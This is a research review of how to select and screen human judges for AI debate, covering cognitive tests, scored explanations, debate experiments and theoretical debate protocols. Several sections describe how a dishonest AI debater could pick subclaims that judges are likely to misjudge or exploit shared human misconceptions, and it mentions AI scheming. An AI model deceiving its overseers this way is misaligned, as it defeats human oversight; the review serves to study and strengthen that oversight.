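Most of the tests were more informative about people of below-average ability than about people above it. Judging by the formula for information, this is probably because people who reason well and people who reason extremely well will both get nearly all the bean problems right, so their scores can't distinguish them. The numeracy questions in the Good Judgment Project had the same problem to a greater degree.

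Merkle and colleagues added to the difficulty by capping each test's score at the highest achieved in the pilot, so later participants who beat that score got no extra credit. For finding the top 10% of forecasters, they recommend mostly the same quick tests, possibly with the Berlin test. But the tests are better for ruling out poor candidates than for picking the best from a group of good ones.

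The researchers also measured calibration directly, with a task that mixed ordinary general-knowledge questions with questions that nobody could answer. The calibration score, based on the ordinary questions, was so uninformative at every level of ability that they left it out of the adaptive test. The political quiz in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition had been little more informative.

Calibration quizzes may still be useful for choosing judges. In this model, a test counts as informative if it agrees with the other tests, nearly all of which measure reasoning ability or knowledge. If calibration is a different quality, even a good measure of it will count as uninformative. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that tests with little information may capture an aspect of forecasting that a single measure of ability misses.

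The correlations between the pilot's tests fit this explanation. The calibration score had an average correlation of only .20 with the other scores, while the matrix puzzles averaged .44. The calibration score correlated most strongly with the number of general-knowledge questions people got right (.44), which again suggests that knowledge improves calibration scores. It correlated next most strongly with the coherence scale (.33), so coherent people may be better calibrated as well as more accurate, though 170 people are too few to be sure.

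In the pilot, the correlation between calibration and the Berlin test was only .05. This fits poorly with Winman and colleagues' result, although they used a broader measure of numeracy and a different kind of quiz, and the pilot's calibration score may also have been noisy. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using the Berlin test to find calibrated judges. If calibration has little to do with what these tests share, a high overall score is only weak evidence that events a person rates as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

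### Why the correlations are higher than in tournaments

In Mellers and colleagues' tournament, tests correlated .31 with accuracy, even with the best possible weights. In the main study here, the correlation was about .67. Part of the difference comes from the participants. The tournament's volunteers were unusually able graduates, while recruiting on Facebook, as the pilot did, probably reaches a wider range of people.

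A wider range of ability can't be the whole explanation. If ability varied 1.5 times as much in the new sample, the formula for restriction of range would raise the correlation from .31 to only .44. The paid workers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition also included few graduates, yet the traits predicted their accuracy on new questions with a correlation of just .21.

The pilot's tests were also more reliable as a set. The twenty scores had an average correlation of .33 with each other, which implies a reliability of about .91 for their average. No individual test in Mellers and colleagues' study was nearly that reliable.

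The questions probably matter at least as much. A forecaster who sensibly gives a yes-or-no event a 10% chance still looks wrong one time in ten. A question about food prices produces five errors of measurable size, so luck affects the score less. Everybody also answered at about the same time, so nobody gained an advantage by waiting for news.

However, the new questions resemble the tests more closely than questions about wars and elections do. In all of them, people have to extend a series of past values, as in a number-series test. People who don't understand the format also score badly on them. Some of the answers that Setti and colleagues analysed were more than nine historical standard deviations from the outcome, which suggests confusion or carelessness more than poor foresight. People who give such answers will probably also do badly on the bean problems, and a few of them can raise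 a correlation considerably.

A debate judge usually gives one probability for one claim, with a debater on each side explaining what the evidence means. The correlation between these tests and accuracy in that setting could easily be much lower than .67.

### Scoring written explanations

Another way to assess people without a track record is to read their reasons. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project could write a short explanation of each forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score 55,463 of these explanations for sixty patterns, such as using statistics from similar cases, oversimplifying, or expressing extreme confidence. Each pattern scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if there was some evidence of it, and 2 if it was clear. A regression combined the scores into one number, keeping only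 the patterns that helped predict accuracy.

The combined score correlated .19 with the accuracy of a single forecast relative to other people's forecasts at the time. When the researchers averaged each forecaster's scores over a season, the correlation with that person's accuracy was .51, higher largely because luck matters less over many questions. One explanation is enough to produce a score, but it is weak evidence about the person who wrote it.

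The most accurate forecasters tended to give probabilities that fitted their explanations and to consider how much time was left. Less accurate ones oversimplified or treated the case as unique. Causal explanations were more common than statistical ones (77% versus 19%).

As with the cognitive tests, low explanation scores were more informative than high ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasters into nine equal-sized groups by these scores. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 on a standardised scale across the bottom three groups, but by only 0.08 across the top three. For single forecasts, nearly all of the improvement was in the bottom third.

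Past accuracy was still the better predictor. The previous season's accuracy correlated .70 with the current season's, while the explanation score correlated .55. The comparison favoured the explanation score, because the explanations came from the same season as the accuracy being predicted. It therefore doesn't show whether good explanations predict good judgment later, which an organiser choosing judges needs to know. Both correlations also reflect participation, because the accuracy measure gave more weight to people who answered more questions.

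The forecasts date from 2011 to 2015, so the language model's training data might have included the outcomes. The researchers checked this by applying their scoring to a separate set of forecasts made after the training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to .16 for single forecasts and .46 for forecasters, so prior exposure to the outcomes can't account for most of the result.

Human readers were worse than the model at predicting accuracy on the tournament data. In the last season, other forecasters used a checklist from the project's training to rate the usefulness of 5,190 of the explanations, without seeing the probabilities. Their average ratings correlated .07 with the accuracy of single forecasts and .40 with the accuracy of forecasters, compared with .23 and .50 for the model's scores. On the later set of forecasts, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts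 about as well as the model did, but were much worse at predicting the accuracy of forecasters.

The readers tended to rate longer explanations more highly. The square root of the number of words correlated .62 with the average rating, although longer explanations were no more likely to accompany an accurate forecast. These readers had forecast the same questions themselves and had a checklist to follow. If debate judges respond to length in the same way, a debater could gain by writing more, whether or not the debater was right.

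Organisers could ask candidate judges to explain their probabilities in practice debates, then score the explanations cheaply. Scoring all 55,463 explanations from the forecasting tournament cost about $400. But the forecasters had to find their own reasons, while a judge has just read both debaters' reasons. A judge who believes a dishonest debater and repeats the argument, including its statistics and careful treatment of timing, might score very well despite reaching the wrong answer.

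## Experiments with human judges of debates

In four experiments, people judged debates and said how sure they were of their decisions. None of the main results relates a judge's accuracy to numeracy, intelligence, actively open-minded thinking (AOT) or forecasting record, and the researchers do not appear to have measured these traits. The evidence on who judges well is therefore indirect, and comes from how accurate and well calibrated each group of judges was and how much the judges within a group differed.

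### Debates about short stories

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could show the judge short passages from it, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round.

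Nineteen people, most of them practiced at weighing arguments, took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal argument.

The judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates between humans and 74% of the "consultancies", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges chose the right answer in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

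Judges' final confidence differed from the proportion correct by an average of 11 percentage points for human debates and 16 or 17 points for the other formats, measured within ten-point bands of confidence. Judges were somewhat underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

Those confident mistakes lowered judges' scores. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who said 50% scored −1, while one who said 99% scored −0.01 if right and −6.64 if wrong. In human debates, judges averaged −0.89, or about −0.8 without the penalty. If they had chosen the same answers but said 84% every time, they would have averaged −0.63. Their probabilities therefore scored worse than a fixed probability would have, even though they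 competed on a leader board and learned the right answer after every debate.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story but with AI debaters and hired judges. They recruited 30 people through Pareto, a company that finds workers by referral, and kept 21 after a training phase and a test. They selected judges based on their agreement with one another and how well they explained their decisions. They ignored how often the judges were right, because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

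Agreement with others and the quality of written explanations both predicted accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, so this was a sensible way to select judges. But Khan and colleagues do not compare the 21 judges they kept with the nine they dropped, so it is unclear how much the selection helped.

The judges got 88% right after debates and 78% after consultancies, while people who saw only the question and the two answers got 60%. The judges were underconfident in debates. They were at least 75% sure of about two-thirds of their answers, and 94% of those were correct. The form capped confidence at 95%, which prevents the worst errors of overconfidence and is easy to copy.

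### How much the judges differed

At New York University, the two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck accounts for some of this. Judges averaged only about eight human debates each, and a judge with an 84% chance of being right in each debate would get all eight right about a quarter of the time.

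The researchers fitted a statistical model that separates skill from luck. By its estimates, an average judge would be right in 86% of human debates, a judge one standard deviation better in 90%, and a judge one standard deviation worse in 79%. When the judge hears a single AI adviser, estimated accuracy varies much more between judges, from about 52% to 97%, but this range is very rough because it rests on only 76 sessions.

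Khan and colleagues also found that judges differed less from one another after debates than after consultancies. This was mainly because some people coped much better than others with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent points out mistakes that only a good judge would otherwise notice, so choosing good judges may matter less.

The spread suggests that some people are better judges than others, but it doesn't explain why. It also limits how much a test could help in choosing judges. Suppose a test correlates .30 with judging skill, about the same as the best combination of traits in Mellers and colleagues' tournament. If skill varies as much as the New York model suggests, judges who scored in the top half on the test would be right about 87% of the time, compared with about 84% for those in the bottom half.

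The gap could be wider among the general public, because nearly all the New York judges had experience in argument. The calculation also covers only accuracy. Neither study shows whether a judge who is well calibrated in one set of debates stays well calibrated in the next.

Combining judges' assessments made more difference. When Khan and colleagues added up the confidence that several judges placed in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, accuracy after debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

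Both teams also read through the wrong decisions to see what had gone wrong. A decision could have several causes.

| Cause of a wrong decision after a debate | New York University, human debaters | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed something important | 38% | 25% |
| Judge's intuition was wrong | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | not possible |
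| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | not listed | 2% |

Judges were careless much more often than they were illogical. This suggests that matrix puzzles may not be a good way to select judges, although questions about stories require little mathematics, and numeracy could matter more in a debate about statistics. Practice debates seem better suited to identifying careless judges, because they test whether someone reads a whole transcript closely.

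Haran and colleagues found that people with low AOT scores looked at less evidence before answering, and stopping a debate after one round resembles that failing. But requiring every debate to last at least two rounds would prevent the mistake without any questionnaire. The New York researchers suggest such a rule, and Khan and colleagues' debates always lasted three rounds.

### Judges with opinions of their own

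Judges of the story debates had no initial reason to favour either side, and in New York 91% of their opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already held strong views. They surveyed 650 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and selected 68, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were sceptical of it.

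These judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They answered once at the start and again after three rounds in which two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and took questions. The claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers.

After the debate, accuracy rose from 64% to 71% among the mainstream judges and from 62% to 69% among the sceptics. People's general views on the pandemic therefore only very weakly predicted how well they judged particular claims, both before and after the debate. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, overall accuracy fell from 61% to 60%.

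The two groups combined were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Their Brier score after debates, doubled to match the 0-to-2 scale, was 0.46. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.50, and saying 70% for every chosen answer would have scored 0.42. As in New York, the judges' confidence scored worse than a fixed number equal to their success rate.

The question the judges answered may be part of the problem. Rahman and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 100, and some judges gave 40 or less to an answer they had just chosen from two. Someone who thinks an answer has a 30% chance of being right should pick the other one. These judges were probably describing how strongly they felt. After a debate they were right 77% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had started out most confident. Low numeracy could cause this mistake, but so could an unclear form.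 Asking "how likely is it that your answer is right, from 50% to 100%?" might improve calibration with less effort than testing the judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes the largest of the four experiments, with 507 people from Prolific. They had to be native English speakers with approval for at least 95% of their earlier work on the site. The debates covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic airliners never existed.

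Each judge gave an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with the debate but did not clearly change with a single adviser (51% before and 49% after). Judges who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain about four percentage points more from the debate, but that difference could be due to chance.

People's confidence after reading a debate helped somewhat to predict whether they were right. Of everyone who read a debate and answered its question, including people who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who put their confidence at 85 or higher. An organiser could reasonably give confident answers more weight, but should not treat stated confidence as the probability of being right.

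The researchers also combined the answers of several judges. The accuracy of a simple vote rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and the accuracy of a vote weighted by confidence rose from 46% to 65%. Discussing the debate in small groups did not raise accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

The next table puts the four experiments together.

| Experiment | Judges | Right without the debate | Right after the debate |
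|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | 19, mostly experienced debaters | about 50% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 hired and filtered | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 chosen for their views | 63% | 70% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | members of the public | 41% | 58% |

The most carefully chosen judges did best, but probably not mainly because of how they were chosen. In the story debates, judges saw quotations they knew to be genuine, and in a survey of Khan and colleagues' judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In the debates on science and technology, judges had only the debaters' claims to go on, and many began with a false belief. The 30-point gap between the highest and lowest accuracy is also much larger than the estimated gap between good and weak judges in New York.

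The largest experiment cannot help identify good judges, because each person judged only one debate and a single answer cannot show whether a judge was skilled or lucky. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a study of subjective questions with AI models as judges, recommends measuring judges' prior beliefs and biases in future work. The COVID-19 results suggest that prior beliefs alone would reveal little about who judges well.

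### Who resists persuasion

A judge of AI debaters may face exceptionally persuasive arguments. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert human persuaders. Debate partly protects against this because both sides can use the same system. Courts cannot give both sides the same advocate, and adversarial trials are often criticised for favouring the side with the more skilful one.

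To test the effect of more persuasive arguments, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 32 versions of its argument for each turn and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. As the arguments became more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate after hearing a single adviser but more accurate after hearing a debate, because the honest debater gained more from the extra persuasiveness than the dishonest one. Results were similar in a smaller test with human judges, who were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models.

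Rahman and colleagues' results offer evidence on one trait that might make a person hard to mislead, scepticism about the COVID-19 consensus. The table shows how often judges finished with the right answer after hearing a single adviser.

| What the adviser did | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Argued against the judge's correct answer | 40% | 61% |
| Agreed with the judge's wrong answer | 9% | 28% |
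| Argued against the judge's wrong answer | 78% | 72% |
| Agreed with the judge's correct answer | 91% | 88% |

The sceptics did much better when the adviser was wrong and only slightly worse when the adviser was right. This suggests they trusted the adviser less without being much more stubborn. A general distrust of advisers might be useful in a judge and would be worth measuring directly.

The evidence is thin, though. Each percentage is based on 40 to 76 sessions, and the same people took part in several. When Rahman and colleagues modelled accuracy across all the consultancies, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. After debates, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the trait may help only when nobody is there to contradict a dishonest adviser.

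Judges who started with a correct answer were also more likely to keep it after hearing one adviser if they were confident. Of those with little confidence, 41% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 27% of the most confident. In debates, the rates were almost equal (12% and 13%). But judges in debates corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had held with little confidence and only 33% of those they had held most confidently. Choosing judges who stick to their answers would therefore have little benefit in a debate and would probably make their mistakes harder to correct.

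These experiments cannot show whether numeracy or AOT would protect a judge from deception. The closest evidence on AOT is still the Argument Evaluation Test, in which open-minded students were better at following argument quality, but nobody in that test was trying to deceive them.

### How judging differs from forecasting

Judges have much less time than tournament forecasters, whose questions stayed open for months. A session in Rahman and colleagues' experiment took about eleven minutes. In the human debates in New York, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story, all of it chosen by the debaters. Forecasters gained from updating their judgments frequently, but judges had little chance to do so.

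Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or only read a finished transcript. This weakens the case for expecting high AOT scorers to do better just because they can ask questions. It does not rule out a benefit from independent research, because the judges could not look anything up.

A judge also has to allow for debaters who choose evidence to mislead. The New York judges developed their own habits for this, such as counting an obvious lie heavily against the debater who told it. Such habits can backfire, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and a dishonest debater can make an honest opponent look like a liar. Forecasting questions give people little practice at judging arguments from someone who is trying to mislead them.

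Base rates also play a different part in judging debates than in forecasting. Superforecasters did well partly because they knew that most things stay as they are. In the debate experiments, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, so a judge who knew nothing about the subject should have started at 50%. If debaters choose which answers to defend, as they might in real use, a judge would also need some idea of how often such debaters are right.

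The hardest difference to overcome is that judges, unlike forecasters, may never get feedback, because researchers designed debate for situations in which nobody may know the answer. The New York judges learned the answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss their mistakes, while Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback after the initial training so that judges would not keep learning during the test.

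*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that breaking a large question into smaller ones will sometimes leave judgments on which human experts disagree. In AI safety research, for example, a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. The theorems about debate assume that a single person can answer each small question clearly and correctly, and current methods mostly do too.

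Organisers would have to assume that judges are as well calibrated on questions that never get an answer as they were in practice debates. For training AI systems by debate, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recommends recruiting skilled judges, giving them calibration training and continuous feedback, and testing them on questions where they hold strong but mistaken beliefs. These tests would show more about a judge's calibration than more questions about unfamiliar stories.

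## What screening could deliver and what debate requires

How good judges have to be depends on their job. In the experiments, they read whole debates and picked an answer. In the mathematical work on debate, people answer a few narrow questions and AI systems do everything else, including most of the work with probabilities.

### Human judgment as the standard of correctness

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider tasks that are too long for a person to check, such as drafting a law or a contract. They assume a person could check each step, given enough time. One AI system carries out the steps and writes them down. A second looks for a mistake and can stop the debate at any step it disputes, and people then judge only that step. The number of human judgments therefore doesn't grow with the length of the task.

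In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The first system collects the published studies and leaves out any with clear flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of opinion, so for each study the system gives the probability that a person would see a clear flaw, say 75%. If the second system disputes this estimate, the organisers ask human raters. The first system wins if the fraction of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

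The raters answer only yes or no. The 75% is a forecast of their answers, and it counts as correct even if three-quarters of them see a flaw that isn't there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define correctness by human judgment, so their theorem shows that debate leads to the conclusion people would reach if they checked every step themselves. It guarantees a true conclusion only if we also assume that the raters' answers match the facts.

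Under this definition, choosing different raters changes which answers are correct. The raters' mistakes also persist, because people judge debates only during training. Afterwards, users trust the first system's output unless the second points out a flaw.

How close the forecast has to be depends on a number K, which limits how much the final answer can change when the raters' answers change. If K is 1, a shift of one percentage point in the raters' answers to every question moves the probability of a final "yes" by no more than one point. The rules are

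- d = 150 × K, rounded up
- tolerance = 1 / (4 × d)
- ratings needed = 192 × d² × ln 100

With K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, and a single disputed step needs about 20 million ratings. K can be 10 if the answer is "yes" only when ten separate subclaims are all true. The tolerance is then 1/6,000, and a single disputed step needs about 2 billion ratings.

Nobody would run a debate this way, because the constants were chosen to make a proof work. A pollster would need only about 350,000 people for a margin of error of 1/600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified the theorem with Lean, a computer program for checking proofs. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers to trust those if in doubt. But under the published rules, the number of ratings grows with the square of K, so debates whose outcome is very sensitive to human answers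 need a very large number of ratings.

The theorem requires a large group whose answers stay the same from one sample to the next, even if those answers are wrong. It doesn't require a person whose sense of probability is accurate to 0.17 percentage points, and no test could find one.

### When an AI system gives the probabilities

Judges do not give probabilities in prover-estimator debate either. In the July 2026 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper, one system, the prover, makes an argument, and another, the estimator, puts probabilities on its subclaims. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it into further subclaims. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true.

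The prover gains the difference between the human judge's answer (1 for true, 0 for false) and the estimator's probability if it gets the direction right, and loses the difference if it gets it wrong. Suppose the estimator gives a claim 70% and the prover calls this too low. The prover gains 0.3 if the judge answers "true" and loses 0.7 if the judge answers "false". If judges call 70% of such claims true, the prover breaks even on average. If they call 80% of them true, it gains an average of 0.10 per debate. Training then pushes the estimator towards 80%, so it becomes calibrated to the judges' answers, even if only 70% of the claims are true.

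In the earlier rounds no person is involved, and the prover gains by finding inconsistencies between the estimator's probability for a claim and its probabilities for the parts of that claim. This works only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong. The limit has to hold however the errors are related to one another.

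Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. Suppose twenty of thirty studies are favourable, and each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong. The majority disappears if five of them are wrong. If the errors are independent, that happens about 0.3% of the time. But if four laboratories ran five of the favourable studies each, and one faulty instrument ruins all of a laboratory's results, it could happen up to 20% of the time. That limit is four times the 5% chance of error in each study, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs ten subclaims all to be true, ρ is 10, and a 5% chance of error in each subclaim could make the conclusion wrong half the time.

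If an argument is unstable, a dishonest estimator could spread a large error over many subclaims, each off by too little for the prover to gain from pointing it out. An honest prover whose only argument is unstable may therefore lose despite being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because an honest estimator can still beat a false argument, stable or not. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error.

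Prover-estimator debate also needs consistent judges. An honest prover's average reward is (1/ρ)^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, or about 0.004. If new judges said "true" one percentage point more often than the estimator expected, the prover could earn 0.01 per debate just by claiming that the last probability was too low. That is more than twice its reward for a correct answer, and the prover could keep earning it until the estimator adjusted.

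### How errors compound

Suppose a true conclusion depends on ten subclaims, and a judge's errors on them are independent. The table shows how often the judge would be right about all ten, with fifty subclaims for comparison.

| Right on each subclaim | Right on all ten | Right on all fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Debate has this problem too if a dishonest debater can predict the judge's answers, even though the judge sees only one subclaim. The debater picks that subclaim and needs only one on which the judge is wrong. With a judge who is right 95% of the time, 40% of ten-part arguments contain such a subclaim, so the judge decides only 60% of debates correctly. If the organisers picked the subclaim at random, the same judge would decide 95% correctly.

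The 60% figure depends on the errors being independent. If a judge's errors always came together, for example because a bad day or a confusing topic made all ten answers wrong, the judge would be right about all ten 95% of the time. If no argument ever contained more than one error, the figure would be 50%.

Subclaims can also depend on one another through shared evidence, and a judge who is perfectly calibrated on each one could then still contribute to a badly overconfident conclusion. Suppose three experiments each favour a conclusion by odds of 4 to 1. If they are independent and the conclusion started at even odds, together they raise the odds to 64 to 1, or 98%. If all three analyse the same data, they may be worth no more than one experiment, which would put the probability at 80%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may fail because it has no good way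 to combine correlated evidence.

### How much selection improves the judges

Personnel psychologists have a simple formula for what a selection test achieves:

average gain = validity × selection intensity

The gain from screening is how far the people selected are, on average, above the mean applicant on the skill that matters, in standard deviations. Selection intensity is the same measure for test scores. If test scores follow a bell curve, selection intensity is 0.80 when an organiser keeps the top half of applicants and 1.755 when the organiser keeps the top 10%.

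The table applies the formula to the top 10%, using three validities from earlier sections. The last column assumes that skill follows a bell curve too.

| Basis for selection | Validity | Average gain | Selected people who are below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits measured before the Good Judgment Project's tournament | .31 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Track record of paid workers | .55 | 0.97 | 13% |
| Cognitive tests in Merkle and colleagues' main study | .67 | 1.18 | 7% |

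With a validity of .31, an organiser who turned away nine in ten applicants would still hire a worse-than-average person more than a quarter of the time. The people hired would also vary almost as much as the applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.96 compared with 1 for all applicants. With a validity of .67, the standard deviation falls to 0.79 and the typical person hired is at about the 88th percentile of applicants.

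All three validities are for predicting forecasting accuracy, and they could be much lower for predicting how well people judge debates. The formula probably also overstates the benefit of screening with the tests that Merkle and colleagues studied, because those tests distinguish less well among strong candidates than among weak ones.

Under the statistical model of the New York debates, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for an average judge. If the validities carried over, selection would raise average accuracy to about 88% with a validity of .31 and about 91% with a validity of .67. The chance of being right about all of ten independent subclaims would rise from 22% to a little under 30% with the lower validity and a little under 40% with the higher.

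Reaching 95% would take judges between 2.5 and 3 standard deviations above average. With a validity of .67, the organiser would have to keep fewer than one applicant in 5,000. This estimate extrapolates the New York model well beyond its data. The 86% was also for whole debates about short stories, and a well-chosen subclaim, such as which version of a software library is running, should be much easier to judge.

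Asking more people is far cheaper than screening them. If three ordinary judges are each right 86% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 95% of the time. With five judges, it is right 98% of the time. On these assumptions, three people hired without a test would do better than one person from the top 10%.

### Errors that judges share

Voting does better in the comparison because the judges' errors are assumed to be independent. Suppose the error in each judge's probabilities has two parts, one specific to that judge with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and one shared by all the judges with a standard deviation of 5. One judge's typical error is then about 16 points. Averaging nine judges reduces it to about 7, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 5. Adding more judges barely reduces it further, because averaging does not remove the shared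 error.

Voting can even do harm. On a claim that only 30% of the pool would judge correctly, one judge picked at random has a 30% chance of being right, but a majority of nine has only a 10% chance. The organiser might also take the fairly solid majority for the wrong answer as a sign of reliability.

Selection doesn't remove shared errors unless the test measures the knowledge or habit that would prevent them. People who solve matrix puzzles well may believe the same outdated claim about a drug as everyone else. Stricter selection could make these errors more common by filling the pool with people who have similar training and read the same sources.

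In doubly-efficient debate the opposing system chooses the step that people judge, and in prover-estimator debate the prover does. A shared error on 5% of subclaims can therefore do more damage than it would if the subclaims came up at random. A debater that can choose among fifty subclaims has a 92% chance of finding at least one in that 5%, if the errors fall independently. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that training AI systems that do research against human review removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

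A judge's errors of this kind may not show up in any screening test. A judge could get 95% of a large sample of practice subclaims right and still be wrong about most of the subclaims that reach them in a debate, because a debater chose ones the judge would get wrong.

An honest opponent can explain why the judges' belief is false, and that may be enough to correct a simple mistake. But if the judges keep the belief, training rewards the debater that agrees with them, and the honest debater learns to agree too.

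Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, note that a safety plan from the UK's AI Security Institute and a research agenda from Anthropic both identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate. In their model, the organiser designs a procedure for consulting people, including how the judges are trained and when they are consulted. Hilton and Irving say this procedure must both cope with noise, which it can do by asking enough people, and remain safe when people are systematically wrong, which asking more people doesn't achieve.

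Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise leave flawed human judgment as an open problem. They ask whether debate could still work if people answered a limited set of questions wrongly, and whether it would help if that set were random. The random case is presumably easier, because the errors wouldn't cluster in the subclaims that matter most. But human misconceptions are not random, and an AI system trained on large amounts of human writing can probably identify many of them.

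### Ways to limit the damage

One reply is to accept only arguments that still hold if a few answers are wrong. A claim supported by thirty studies is safer than one that depends on ten steps all being correct, and a debater can often choose which kind of argument to make. In the software example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have the prover supply many tests of its code, so that no single test has to be conclusive. They suggest handling mathematical proofs separately, because one false step invalidates a proof but a computer can check every step.

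Stability gives less protection against shared errors than against independent ones, as the drug example showed. If one misconception affects five of the twenty favourable studies, there is no longer a favourable majority. The prover also has to know a stable argument for the right answer, and some questions may not have one.

Judges could also decline to answer when they are unsure. If Khan and colleagues had counted only the answers of which their judges were at least 75% sure, about two-thirds of the total, accuracy would have risen from 88% to 94%. But many arguments would go unsettled. A judge who declines a third of all subclaims, each independently of the others, would answer all ten in an argument less than 2% of the time. Debaters could replace the unanswered subclaims, but that gives a dishonest debater more subclaims to choose from. Declining when unsure also doesn't prevent errors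 caused by shared misconceptions that people hold with confidence.

Recalibration corrects for consistent overconfidence. If a judge's 80% answers have been right 65% of the time, their 80% is read as 65%. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes a more detailed version that uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. The theory measures sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell true claims from false ones, separately from bias, which is how ready they are to say "true".

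Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims but also 40% of false ones. If half the claims are true, the judge is right 75% of the time. Under the theory's usual assumptions, someone with the same sensitivity and no bias would accept 78% of true claims and 22% of false ones. An organiser could get this result by requiring more confidence before counting an answer as "true". The judge would accept far fewer falsehoods, which may matter a great deal for safety, but overall accuracy would rise only to 78%. The remaining errors come from limited sensitivity, and adjusting the judge's answers cannot remove them.

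A correction also goes out of date, because the organiser works it out from past debates while the debaters are still learning which arguments persuade the judge. If a new style of argument makes the judge accept 60% of false claims, a correction based on a lower past rate is too small.

Test subclaims with known answers would reveal such changes. The organiser mixes them in with the real ones so that judges can't tell which is which. This is the most direct way to measure a judge, but showing high accuracy takes a long time. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a 5% chance of getting 59 test subclaims right in a row, so 59 correct answers in a row are good evidence of accuracy above 95%. Showing accuracy above 98% in the same way takes 149. At eleven minutes each, the length of a session in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 149 subclaims would take 27 hours. A judge who is right 98%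 of the time would have only a 30% chance of getting through the first 59 without a mistake.

Testing the pool as a whole is more practical. If nine judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong on fewer than one claim in a thousand. An organiser who finds the majority wrong on 3% of the test subclaims therefore knows that nearly all of those errors are shared, and can examine the claims to see what the judges misunderstood. Training or a written briefing might then correct the misunderstanding, which no change to the selection test would have done.

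The test subclaims should include some that an AI system has selected as likely to be misjudged. *Can we trust the judge?* describes a similar proposal by Buhl and colleagues, in which organisers hold one debater fixed and train the other to find flaws in its answers that a human judge might miss.

None of these tests can reveal misconceptions that come up only on questions nobody has answered yet.

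### Coaching, cost and narrow pools

Job applicants have much more reason to cheat on a test than research volunteers do. The materials for the tests that Merkle and colleagues recommend are on a public website. The bat-and-ball problem is famous, and anyone who learns to compare percentages instead of counts will do well on the bean problems. An applicant working at home can also ask an AI system for the answers.

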